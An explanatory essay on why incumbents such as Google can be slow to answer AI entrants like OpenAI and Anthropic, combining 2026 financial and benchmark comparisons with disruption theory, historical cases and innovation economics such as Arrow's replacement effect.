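# Competition among frontier AI developers and why incumbents such as Google can be slow to respond

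## The frontier developers and what it means for one to be slow

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models write prose and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. As of December 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, compete with these five and often release models that anyone can download.

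Google's researchers invented the technique behind all the leading chatbots, and Google had the chips, money and users before its younger rivals did. Yet OpenAI released a successful chatbot first, and in 2026, after catching up, Google fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic again. Economists would call Google the incumbent, a company with a large, profitable established business that a new technology could replace or reshape. OpenAI and Anthropic are entrants, newer companies with no such business to protect. The labels fit the other developers less well. Meta has an enormous advertising business, but a chatbot is a less obvious substitute for a social network than for a search engine. xAI began as an entrant in 2023 and now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

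Which developer is ahead matters to people besides shareholders. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster or take more risk because its rivals may get there first. If that pressure is strong, a developer's position could affect how long it tests a model before release, and an incumbent rushing to catch up could add to the danger.

### What each developer lives on

Google earns most of its revenue from advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $82 billion came from advertising, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). The search engine accounted for about half of Alphabet's revenue, and Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other companies, accounted for almost a quarter. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, contributes to several of Google's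 sources of revenue. Consumers pay for it through subscriptions, businesses pay for access to it, and it writes answers that appear next to the ads on the search page.

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses and programmers for access to its models. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which drew on reports of a presentation to investors. In 2026 OpenAI also started selling advertising, which it says now brings in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year. PYMNTS put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, so the company spent roughly two dollars for each dollar of revenue and relied on investors to cover the difference.

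Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on business customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to its share prospectus (reported in Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*, 2026). The company came close to breaking even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion.

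Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes roughly $94.3 billion of Anthropic's reported $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 to a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into its shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders, and the accounts record that increase as a loss although no money left the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his analysis of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) even calls Anthropic profitable because of its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. That is a little generous, since the company also had an operating loss of $693 million in those months, but his description is a better guide to Anthropic's health than the $104 billion loss.

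Meta funds its models with advertising revenue from Facebook and Instagram, though in the autumn of 2026 it was also trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. xAI depends on SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public and has since agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

### How far apart their resources are

Most of this money eventually goes into compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Google has an unusual advantage in compute because it designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it both uses and sells access to.

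Comparing the three companies' finances takes some care because the entrants often publicise a run rate, which projects revenue from a short period over a whole year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes the run rate as an informal measure that can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

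| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $127.6 billion | about $10 billion (unaudited, unnamed source) | about $17 billion |
| Revenue run rate | about $510 billion (third quarter times four) | about $50 billion, end of November (unaudited, unnamed sources) | above $65 billion, end of July (unaudited) |
| Google Search and other, third quarter | $63.4 billion | no such business | no such business |
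| Google Cloud, third quarter | $30.7 billion | no such business | no such business |
| Capital spending, third quarter | $51.4 billion | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| Free cash flow | –$9.1 billion, third quarter | about –$45 billion, forecast for all of 2026 (unaudited) | no comparable figure |
| Cash | $265.1 billion, including marketable securities | more than $130 billion | about $131 billion, before its November share sale |

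The figures in the Alphabet column come from IBTimes UK. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. Alphabet's quarterly accounts do not get a full audit either, but they follow public accounting rules and the company answers to regulators for them.

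The run rates are much less reliable. At the end of September, The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reported the figure in its title and the Anthropic figure in the table. In November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had ended September with a run rate close to $50 billion. Perhaps the two OpenAI figures measured different things, but a gap of roughly $20 billion is too large for anyone to rank OpenAI and Anthropic on run rates alone.

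Google's search business took in more than twice as much revenue in the quarter as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a large gap even if the estimates are well off. But the two entrants together held about $261 billion in cash, close to Alphabet's total, before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November raised another $81 billion. As long as investors remain willing to fund its rivals, Google's wealth gives it less of an advantage than its revenue suggests.

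They may not remain so. OpenAI recently cut both the size of its funding round and the valuation it was seeking, Hindustan Times reported. Alphabet, by contrast, generated $42.3 billion of cash from its operations in the third quarter, money it did not have to raise from investors. But its capital spending, which had more than doubled in a year, exceeded that amount, so free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares.

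### Who leads at the end of 2026

On tests of capability, OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top two places and Google is close behind. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs a broad set of tests on new models, gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a score of 61 on November 18 in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), placing it third after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In coding, where the model uses a program that lets it edit files and run commands, Neon scored 59 and the best Claude models scored 58, a difference too small to mean much. Neon was also much cheaper, at $6.86 per task compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

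Test scores and users' opinions do not always agree, and in the autumn they differed for models from two companies. GPT-6.2 outscored Neon but had a poor reception. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal blamed that reception for much of OpenAI's stalled growth. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September, also did well on benchmarks, but *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported complaints from Google employees that it disappointed in real work, above all in some coding tasks. Google called it "inaccurate" to say that the model underperforms at coding. Within weeks, Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026).

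ChatGPT is still ahead among consumers. If its 100 million paying users are 8.5% of its weekly users, it has nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet announced in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users. This appears to be a monthly figure, because The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) reported 950 million monthly users for the second quarter, up from 750 million in February. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss, so ChatGPT's lead is probably wider than these totals suggest. But Gemini is growing quickly, and its total excludes people who only read Google's AI answers on the search page.

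Anthropic leads in selling models to businesses. It overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026, helped by its popular coding tool. It is hard to say how secure that lead is. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI grew by nearly 50%, but OpenAI's revenue was then flat through October and November. Google has begun to gain as well. Forlini cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, that show Neon taking market share. Google Cloud's $30.7 billion in revenue can't be used to rank the three companies because it includes ordinary cloud services and sales of TPU hardware as well as access to Gemini.

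### From the transformer to Gemini 4

- **2017.** Researchers at Google publish *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduces the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's leading language models.
- **2021.** Google presents LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, but does not release it to the public.
- **2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November.
- **2023.** Google announces its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opens it to the first users in March.
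- **2025.** Google launches Gemini 3 in mid-November, by the dating in Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*.
- **2026.** After setbacks earlier in the year, Google brings out Gemini 4 in the autumn: Argon at the end of September, Carbon in late October and Neon on November 18.

### Four things that "slow" can mean

People who call Google slow may have quite different failings in mind, and the evidence for them is uneven.

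Google developed the transformer and had a conversational model more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it is a poor example of a company that is slow to invent.

A developer can also be slow to release what it has invented. There is strong evidence that Google was slow in this way from 2021 to 2023, when it kept LaMDA inside the company and released Bard some months after ChatGPT. The evidence is much weaker for late 2026, when Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Even then, Google limited access to some of the models it announced. Argon went first to its own staff and selected cybersecurity partners, and Carbon went first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Such restrictions make slowness harder to judge, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a delay is due to safety or inertia.

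Slowness to commit resources is harder to judge, though Google is plainly not slow in total spending. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, stretching past 2031. The entrants have made similarly large commitments, around $750 billion by the end of the decade for OpenAI and $900.9 billion for Anthropic, much of it spread out to 2045.

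But a data centre can serve search users or cloud customers as easily as it can train the next Gemini, so we can't tell from Alphabet's total how much went to frontier development. Some signs suggest that the frontier was not Google's first priority for part of 2026. In May, the Indian business newspaper Mint reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had admitted that the company was deliberately putting usability ahead of cutting-edge innovation. By July, according to The Decoder, Pichai was saying that Gemini's next leap depended on "much larger base models" (a base model is the general model that a developer trains first and then refines into products). He seems to have been acknowledging that Google had yet to make the bet its position required, although larger models could also have been the ordinary next step in a long plan.

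Finally, a company can be slow to change its main business. Google has changed Search faster than it has changed how it earns money. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that people were adopting "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode, two features that put AI-written answers into Search. Advertising still provides 64% of Alphabet's revenue.

Google's search business has so far kept growing alongside its new AI product. Search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. But Rijo noted that clicks on Google's ads rose by only 8% in the same quarter, against 11% over the first nine months of the year. Click growth could slow while searches increase if AI answers were starting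 to satisfy people before they reached an ad. It could also slow in an ordinary soft quarter for advertising, and one quarter of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

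## When market leaders have lost to newcomers, and when they have not

Google would not be the first rich and technically able company to lose ground to younger rivals. The best-known explanation of such losses comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied the makers of computer disk drives in the early 1990s. In the process he called disruptive innovation, a product starts out worse by the leading firms' usual measures, serves customers they neglect, and improves until it takes their market. This is much narrower than the current use of "disruption" for almost any upset in business.

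### How the leading disk-drive makers lost their lead

The seventeen firms that made disk drives in 1976 were all fairly large and diversified. By 1995, all of them except IBM's drive operation had failed or been acquired. Christensen's history of the industry, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), describes how newcomers sold drives with a new architecture in new market segments, improved them quickly, and then took over the established segments too.

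Most of the new drives were smaller. Mainframes used disks 14 inches across, and the industry moved from those to 8 inches, then 5.25, then 3.5. Each smaller drive at first stored less than the one before it and cost more per megabyte. Minicomputers were the size of a cabinet and used 8-inch drives. Their makers had little interest in the first 5.25-inch models, which held about 10 megabytes, because a minicomputer needed several times that. Makers of desktop computers, then a small and uncertain market, wanted a compact drive with a low total price and could accept the small capacity.

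The established firms were skilled engineers of disk drives. They led the industry in difficult improvements to the drives their customers already bought, and several built working prototypes of the smaller drives. But when they showed the prototypes to their main customers, the customers asked for bigger versions of the old drive instead. Marketing staff therefore forecast poor sales, and managers gave the money and engineers to projects that already had buyers. *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) turned this into a general model in which customers' demands shape how a company allocates its resources. In this model, a firm can fail even when everyone in it acts sensibly. A manager who backs a product that no important customer wants risks her career, so many such proposals are dropped before a chief executive sees them.

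Meanwhile, the small drives improved faster than computer makers' needs grew. Once a 5.25-inch drive could hold enough for a minicomputer, its size and price became reasons to buy it. The 8-inch makers then faced rivals with years of experience making the smaller drives.

Newcomers that became leaders could then make the same mistake. Seagate became a market leader with 5.25-inch drives and had 3.5-inch prototypes by the mid-1980s, but its main customers built full-sized desktop computers and did not want the smaller drives. Conner Peripherals, a start-up, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers.

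The incumbents' delay probably had other causes besides listening to customers. The economist Mitsuru Igami has since attributed much of it to cannibalisation, the loss of a company's existing sales to its own new product.

### Firms organised around an old design

In Christensen's account, managers understand the new product but decide that it isn't worth the money. Managers may also misunderstand the product. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) examines cases where the parts of a product stay much the same but the way they fit together changes. Its simple example is a ceiling fan company encountering its first portable fan. The motor, blades and controls are all familiar, but size and the interplay between the parts now matter in new ways.

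Such a change is hard for an established company because its organisation has come to mirror its product. One team designs the motor and another the blades, and over the years they learn which questions they need to ask each other. They write little of this down. When the design changes, the teams keep asking the old questions, and because each still understands its own part very well, nobody notices the problem. Henderson and Clark describe the damage as "difficult for firms to recognize and hard to correct".

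They tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon chips, where the leading firm changed with almost every generation of equipment. Engineers at Kasper Instruments, an early leader, examined a competing machine from Canon and judged it a copy of their own. It used similar parts, but Canon had changed how those parts interacted, and its machine performed far better. The evidence comes from one specialised industry, and the decisive design change is easier to spot when you know who won. Still, the idea explains how a company can spend heavily on the right technology and end up with an inferior product, which Christensen's theory does not.

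*The Incumbent's Curse* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) describes "organizational filters" that screen out information unrelated to an established company's main tasks, along with routines for making and distributing large volumes of its current product. Both are part of the reason the company succeeded. A company that dropped them to prepare for the next technology would get worse at selling the present one.

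### Kodak, Xerox, Nokia and Microsoft

Kodak invested heavily in digital photography, although popular accounts say it ignored the technology to protect film. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975, and the company later spent billions on digital imaging and was for a time the best-selling digital camera brand in the United States. But nothing in digital photography was as profitable for Kodak as film. Families with film cameras bought film and prints for years, at a high margin for Kodak, whereas a digital camera was a single purchase, and many electronics companies sold similar ones. Before long, families also had phones that took pictures.

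A faster move into digital cameras might not have helped Kodak. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015) calls it a myth that Kodak's Japanese rival Fujifilm survived by making successful digital cameras. Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to build businesses in coatings, cosmetics and document processing, and at the time of the article its cameras barely covered their operating costs. Kodak had spun off its own chemicals division in 1994, 18 years before its bankruptcy, and its managers' worst error may have been their choice of which businesses to keep.

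Xerox failed differently. In the 1970s its Palo Alto research centre, PARC, developed the laser printer, Ethernet networking and a personal computer with a graphical screen. The laser printer earned Xerox billions of dollars, contrary to the usual story that the company made nothing from PARC's work. Apple's engineers saw that work in 1979 under a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares, though Apple is often said to have stolen the best of it. Xerox launched its own office computer with windows, icons and a mouse in 1981, but a single workstation cost more than $16,000.

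Xerox could do excellent research and still have no business in which to use it. It was good at selling products that suited its copier business, where customers paid by the page. Laser printers fit that business because they print pages, but the Ethernet networking standard did not, and its co-inventor Robert Metcalfe left to found 3Com. Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar who traced the companies that took technology out of Xerox, found that the successful ones had usually worked out a different way to make money from it.

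The Finnish company Nokia led the world in mobile phones when the iPhone arrived in 2007. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 of its managers, engineers and outside experts for their study *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), and they describe a frightened company, despite Nokia's reputation for complacency. Senior managers feared Apple and the shareholders, so they pressed their staff for quick results. Middle managers, afraid of their bosses, kept quiet about problems or promised more than they could deliver. Senior managers came to believe that Nokia's software was in better shape than it was, and the company put its effort into the next handsets when it badly needed a new operating system.

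Vuori and Huy's interviewees were looking back on Nokia's collapse, and may have remembered more fear and private doubt than they had felt at the time. I also doubt that fear is the whole explanation, because even without it Nokia would have had to replace ageing software and win over the programmers who were writing apps for Apple.

Microsoft was early to mobile. It sold software for pocket computers and phones years before the iPhone, but it modelled that software on Windows, including the Start menu, even though the screens were only a few inches wide. It also charged handset makers a fee for every phone. Google, then the newcomer, gave Android away because it expected to earn money from searches and advertising on the phones. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive at the time, later regretted that work on Windows had tied up people who could have worked on phones. Microsoft started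 again in 2010 with a phone system that looked nothing like desktop Windows, but by then most app developers had settled on Apple and Google. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion related to its purchase of Nokia's phone business.

### Leaders that answered in time

Microsoft had handled an earlier threat to Windows much better. Netscape released its web browser at the end of 1994. If programs came to run inside browsers, a computer's operating system would matter less. In a May 1995 memo, Bill Gates told his executives that the internet was now the company's highest priority. Microsoft released its own browser that August, gave it away and bundled it with Windows. Within about four years, its browser had overtaken Netscape's.

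Speed was only part of this victory. American courts found that Microsoft had broken antitrust law to protect its Windows monopoly, partly by restricting what computer makers could do with rival browsers. Nobody knows how well a lawful response would have worked. Microsoft could also easily give away a browser because it had no browser revenue to lose and a very profitable operating system to defend.

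IBM's response to the personal computer is a clearer example. In 1980 IBM made most of its money from large computers, and it assigned the job of building a small one to a team in Florida that could ignore many of the company's usual rules. The team bought parts and software from outside suppliers and sold the machine through ordinary shops. The computer went on sale in August 1981, about a year after the team began, and IBM soon led the market. But IBM lost control of the market. As King and Baatartogtokh point out, its endorsement helped make Microsoft's DOS the dominant operating system, which left much of the profit with Microsoft.

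Timothy Bresnahan, Shane Greenstein and Rebecca Henderson compared these two episodes in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012). Both companies did well while their new units had considerable independence. Conflict came later, when the old and new businesses had to share things that a company cannot easily divide, such as its reputation and its relations with distributors. Top management tended to side with the old business. A separate unit therefore seems to be a good way to start a new business, but a less reliable way to sustain it.

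### How often incumbents really fail

A few vivid cases can't show whether market leaders usually lose to newcomers. Chandy and Tellis noticed that most of the evidence for what they called the incumbent's curse came from anecdotes and studies of specialised products, so they assembled a larger historical sample. Their working paper covers 93 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. They counted a product as radical if it used a substantially different core technology and gave customers substantially greater benefits, and a firm as an incumbent if it had sold the previous generation of product.

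Chandy and Tellis concluded that the conventional wisdom "may not always be valid", and later researchers cite their study as evidence that large incumbents are often among the most aggressive radical innovators. Incumbents know their customers, have a name that buyers trust when a product is unfamiliar, and can get that product into shops. They can also afford to wait for it to take off, which took an average of 5.8 years for new products introduced after the Second World War, according to research that Chandy and Tellis cite. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* describes more recent work by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul, which found that incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue technological opportunities and more likely to succeed.

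King and Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory of disruption on 77 cases from two of his books, *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* (written with Michael Raynor). They questioned at least one expert on each case to find out whether it had four elements that the theory requires. To avoid leading the experts, they did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation.

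| Element of the theory | Cases where experts doubted or rejected it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 of 77 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 of 77 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered because of the newcomer | 29 of 77 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions. That figure slightly understates how well Christensen's theory fits the cases, because one strict condition ruled out most of them. Only in 17 cases did improvements outrun customers' needs. The answers also depend on the judgement of very few people per case. But the condition they rejected most often is important, because Christensen needs it to explain why customers would accept a product that is worse by the usual measures.

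The experts did agree that incumbents floundered in about 62% of the cases. But Christensen and Raynor picked those cases to illustrate disruption, so the failure rate among all incumbents facing a new technology is probably lower.

The theory has also been poor at prediction. Christensen and Bower warned that firms staying with 2.5-inch disk drives were overlooking the 1.8-inch drive, just as earlier leaders had overlooked smaller formats. When an executive at Conner Peripherals publicly disagreed, they told him he was making exactly the mistake they had described. The 1.8-inch drive was used in portable music players, but the larger formats dominated and manufacturers stopped making the smaller one. King and Baatartogtokh suggest treating the theory as a warning about short-sighted managers rather than as a forecast, which seems about right.

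The historian Jill Lepore was less forgiving in her New Yorker essay *The Disruption Machine* (2014), which called disruption a theory founded on "panic, anxiety, and shaky evidence". She pointed out that Seagate, supposedly a casualty of disruption, was the largest company in its industry in the year Christensen's first book appeared. She also accused the theory's advocates of circular reasoning, because they explain an established company's failure by saying it failed to disrupt, and its success by saying it hasn't failed yet. Longreads' *Which Kind of Failure Are You* (2014) reprinted that passage.

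Christensen protested that Lepore had ignored the work he had done since that book. In an interview during the dispute, he conceded part of her complaint, saying that people twisted the idea to "justify whatever they wanted to do in the first place". He replied to the statisticians that their measures were too blunt and that careful case studies would support him. King and Baatartogtokh did their interviews partly in response to that defence, and the cases did not support him very well.

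Lepore's charge of circularity is fair as applied to many consultants' versions of the theory, but less fair to Christensen's own, which makes claims specific enough for King and Baatartogtokh to check. Will Oremus of Slate, quoted in EdSurge's *Disputing the Theory Behind Disruptive Innovation* (2014), thought her "cherry-picked counterexamples" did not refute the theory, just as Christensen's cherry-picked examples did not prove it.

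Well-known cases of incumbents losing to newcomers can be a biased sample even when nobody has deliberately cherry-picked them. People remember Kodak because it fell so far, but they tend to forget the incumbents that adopted a new technology and carried on, and the start-ups that challenged them and went bust. In the disk-drive industry, 16 of the 17 original firms (94%) had failed or changed hands by 1995, but most newcomers failed too. Of the 129 firms that entered after 1976, 109 (84%) failed. The figure for incumbents also includes firms that may have sold their drive business at a good price.

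Incumbents can also look weaker than they are because they are outnumbered. Suppose an incumbent has a 30% chance of finding the winning product, each of 20 start-ups has a 5% chance, and these chances are independent. The incumbent is six times as likely to succeed as any one start-up, yet there is a 64% chance that at least one start-up succeeds. King and Baatartogtokh thought something like this happened in at least 30% of their cases, including the rush to open businesses on the early internet. Anyone who compares the incumbent only with the start-up that won will conclude that small companies are better at innovation.

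### How well chatbots fit the pattern

ChatGPT had some traits of a disruptive product when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It was poor by the standards of a search engine, because it could not look up the day's news, did not link to its sources, and stated falsehoods with confidence. But it was simple to use, and it could draft a letter or correct code, which a page of links could not do. It improved quickly, and later versions could search the web and cite their sources, which brought them into direct competition with Google's main product.

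Other parts of Christensen's account fit badly. Search had not obviously become better than people needed, and many users complained about clutter and advertising. OpenAI also did not start in a neglected part of the market and expand from there. ChatGPT attracted a mass audience within weeks, including many people who used Google every day. In 2015, Christensen and two co-authors argued that Uber was not a disruptive company for this reason, since it had started with mainstream taxi customers.

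Google's customers also differ from those of the disk-drive makers Christensen studied. Companies such as Seagate neglected small drives because their customers did not want them. People who search on Google pay nothing, and its revenue comes from advertisers, who had no strong reason to ask for a chatbot or oppose one. If Google's customers made it slow to respond, they must have done so less directly than Seagate's did.

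Google also invented much of the technology, which makes Xerox a closer comparison than Kodak. Henderson and Clark's idea may help explain Google's case. Google had the components, but it had organised its largest business around taking a query, ranking web pages and placing ads beside them. A chatbot combines those components differently. The comparison with Xerox is imperfect, though, because Google eventually turned its inventions into a widely used product.

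OpenAI differs most from the typical disruptive newcomer in its costs. Such a newcomer can usually make money at prices that the incumbent would find unattractive. Small disk drives, for example, were expensive per megabyte, but their makers could sell them at a profit. ChatGPT was free to its first users but expensive for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average cost at a few cents per chat soon after the launch. OpenAI still relies on investors to cover its losses, and their patience gives it an advantage that Chandy and Tellis associate with incumbents.

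High costs ought to favour a company as large as Google. In at least 40% of the cases that King and Baatartogtokh studied, changing conditions had increased the advantages of scale, leaving room for only a few well-placed firms, old or new. Frontier model training is an extreme example of such a market. Google's TPUs and advertising cash should help it remain one of the few, even if it is seldom the first to release a new kind of product.

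Whether chatbots are disruptive also depends on which part of Google we mean. Christensen held that the internet disrupted full-service stockbrokers but helped discount brokers improve what they already did. Similarly, Gemini gives Google Cloud another product to sell to companies that already rent its computers, but in Search the same model could reduce clicks on Google's ads.

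## Why a profitable business weakens the motive to replace it

A better AI answer is worth less to Google than to OpenAI if it also loses Google an ad click. Economists have studied this difference in motive since the 1960s. They first considered an incumbent that nobody could challenge, which has good reason to delay, and later one whose rival might innovate first. The effect of that threat depends on how likely the incumbent thinks it is, and on whether outspending the rival guarantees victory.

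### An incumbent that nobody threatens

In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow compared what a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the saving is large enough, the inventor can collect royalties equal to the profit a monopolist would make with the new method, which Arrow called P′. A monopolist with the same invention would also earn P′, but it was already earning a profit, P, with the old method, so it gains only P′ − P. Economists call the incumbent's weaker incentive to innovate the replacement effect, because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had.

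Arrow found that competition also gives a stronger incentive than monopoly to make smaller inventions. An inventor who cuts a product's cost from c to c′ can charge competitive producers a royalty of at most c − c′ per unit, because they can go back to the old method. A monopolist with the same invention would save c − c′ per unit, but on fewer units than a competitive industry sells, because it limits output to keep its price high.

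As inventions get bigger, the disadvantage to the monopolist grows until it equals the firm's old profit. Beyond that point it stays the same, so it shrinks relative to the new product's profit. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its old product. If the new product would earn 120, the monopolist gains 20, a sixth of what an outsider with the whole market would gain. If the new product would earn 1,000, the monopolist gains 900, or nine-tenths. If Google expected AI assistants to be worth many times as much as Search, it would therefore have almost as strong a motive as OpenAI to build them.

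Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. He said that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could challenge with their own innovations, was closer to competition in his analysis. Google's position in 2022 was closer to that temporary monopoly, though its managers may not have thought so.

### When a rival might get there first

Twenty years later, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered an incumbent that could lose its market to a rival. Such a company has a reason to pre-empt the rival by innovating early. It should compare its profit from the new product with what it would earn if a rival launched that product instead, which may be much less than it earns today.

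An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the result. An incumbent earns 100 from its old product. If it alone has the new product, it will earn 120. If an entrant gets the new product instead, the incumbent will earn 40 and the entrant 60. The incumbent thinks the entrant will arrive with probability p if the incumbent does nothing.

If the incumbent innovates, it earns 120. If it does nothing, it can expect 100(1 − p) + 40p. Its gain from innovating is the difference:

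120 − [100(1 − p) + 40p] = 20 + 60p

| Chance of entry, as the incumbent sees it (p) | Incumbent's gain from innovating | Entrant's gain from innovating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 25% | 35 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 67% | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 74 | 60 |
| 100% | 80 | 60 |

With no threat of entry, the incumbent is in Arrow's position and gains only 20. If the probability of entry is above two-thirds, it has more to gain than the entrant. If entry is otherwise certain, the incumbent would pay up to 80 to keep the market to itself, while the entrant would pay up to 60 to break in. The incumbent can outbid the entrant because a monopoly earns 120, while two competing firms earn 100 between them. Joshua Gans and Scott Stern (2000) also start from the idea that a monopoly earns more than two rivals combined, since competition pushes prices down.

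The incumbent in this example has the money and skill to innovate at any value of p, but it may misjudge the threat. Suppose the project costs 50 and the true chance of entry is 90%, but the incumbent's managers believe it is 20%. They expect a gain of 32 and turn the project down. At the true chance of entry, the expected gain is 74. By doing nothing they can expect to earn 46, when they could have had 70 after paying for the project. The managers made a sensible decision from a bad estimate, though outsiders might blame bureaucracy or cowardice. Managers who greatly overestimate the threat will make the opposite mistake and spend too much on a race they could have ignored.

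### Why uncertainty brings the replacement effect back

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that research is predictable, so the firm that values an invention most can make sure of getting it. They concluded that a monopoly would tend to stay with the same firm, and argued informally that this would still hold under some uncertainty. Jennifer Reinganum (1983) added uncertainty to the model in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* and found the opposite. When each firm chooses its best level of spending given what the other spends, the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Reinganum therefore expected the incumbent to win the patent less than half the time, and thought lasting monopolies were much less of a concern.

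An incumbent has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning money from its old product until someone invents the new one. Extra spending makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the old product earns 100 a year, and whoever invents the new one will take the whole market and earn 120 a year. An entrant that succeeds a year sooner gains an extra 120, while an incumbent gains only 20 because it gives up a year of the old profit. Both firms have the same reason to fear losing the race, but a delay in which neither wins hurts the incumbent less.

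This argument is strongest for inventions so good that the winner takes nearly the whole market. If the loser can keep a decent share, the incumbent's wish to avoid sharing the market can outweigh the pull of its present income, and it may try to innovate before its rivals do. Frontier AI has the uncertain timing that Reinganum described, since developers can't be sure what a larger training run will produce, but so far no single winner has taken the market.

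### What changes when nobody can own the invention

Pre-emption also depends on whether the winner can sell its invention. Stephen Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result holds only if patents cannot be sold. If they can, an entrant that is better at research should always win the race. In the illustration, an entrant earns 60 from the new product and acquiring it would be worth 80 to the incumbent, so both benefit from a sale at any price in between. Gans and Stern found that an incumbent in such a market still has a reason to keep its own research laboratory, because the threat to copy the invention helps it bargain.

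OpenAI had no patent that kept others from launching a chatbot, and Google could not have kept OpenAI out by launching first. Suppose the incumbent in the illustration earns 55 when both firms have the new product. If entry is certain, innovating raises its profit from 40 to 55, a gain of 15. That is slightly less than the 20 it would gain with no threat of entry, so the threat gives it no extra reason to innovate. But if its existing customers and its place on their phones let it keep 90, innovating would gain it 50. When a company cannot shut out rivals, its motive to respond depends heavily on how much of the market it can expect to hold after responding.

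The replacement effect can weaken when many firms compete to replace a product. Guido Cozzi argued in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (2007) that an incumbent should ignore its old profit if its own research doesn't affect when that profit ends. If enough other firms are working on a replacement, the old product will become obsolete on the same date whatever the incumbent does, so it has as much reason as anyone else to work on the new one. In late 2021 Google could reasonably think it had some control over that date, but that is much harder to believe now that more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week.

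### How much cannibalisation slowed the disk-drive makers

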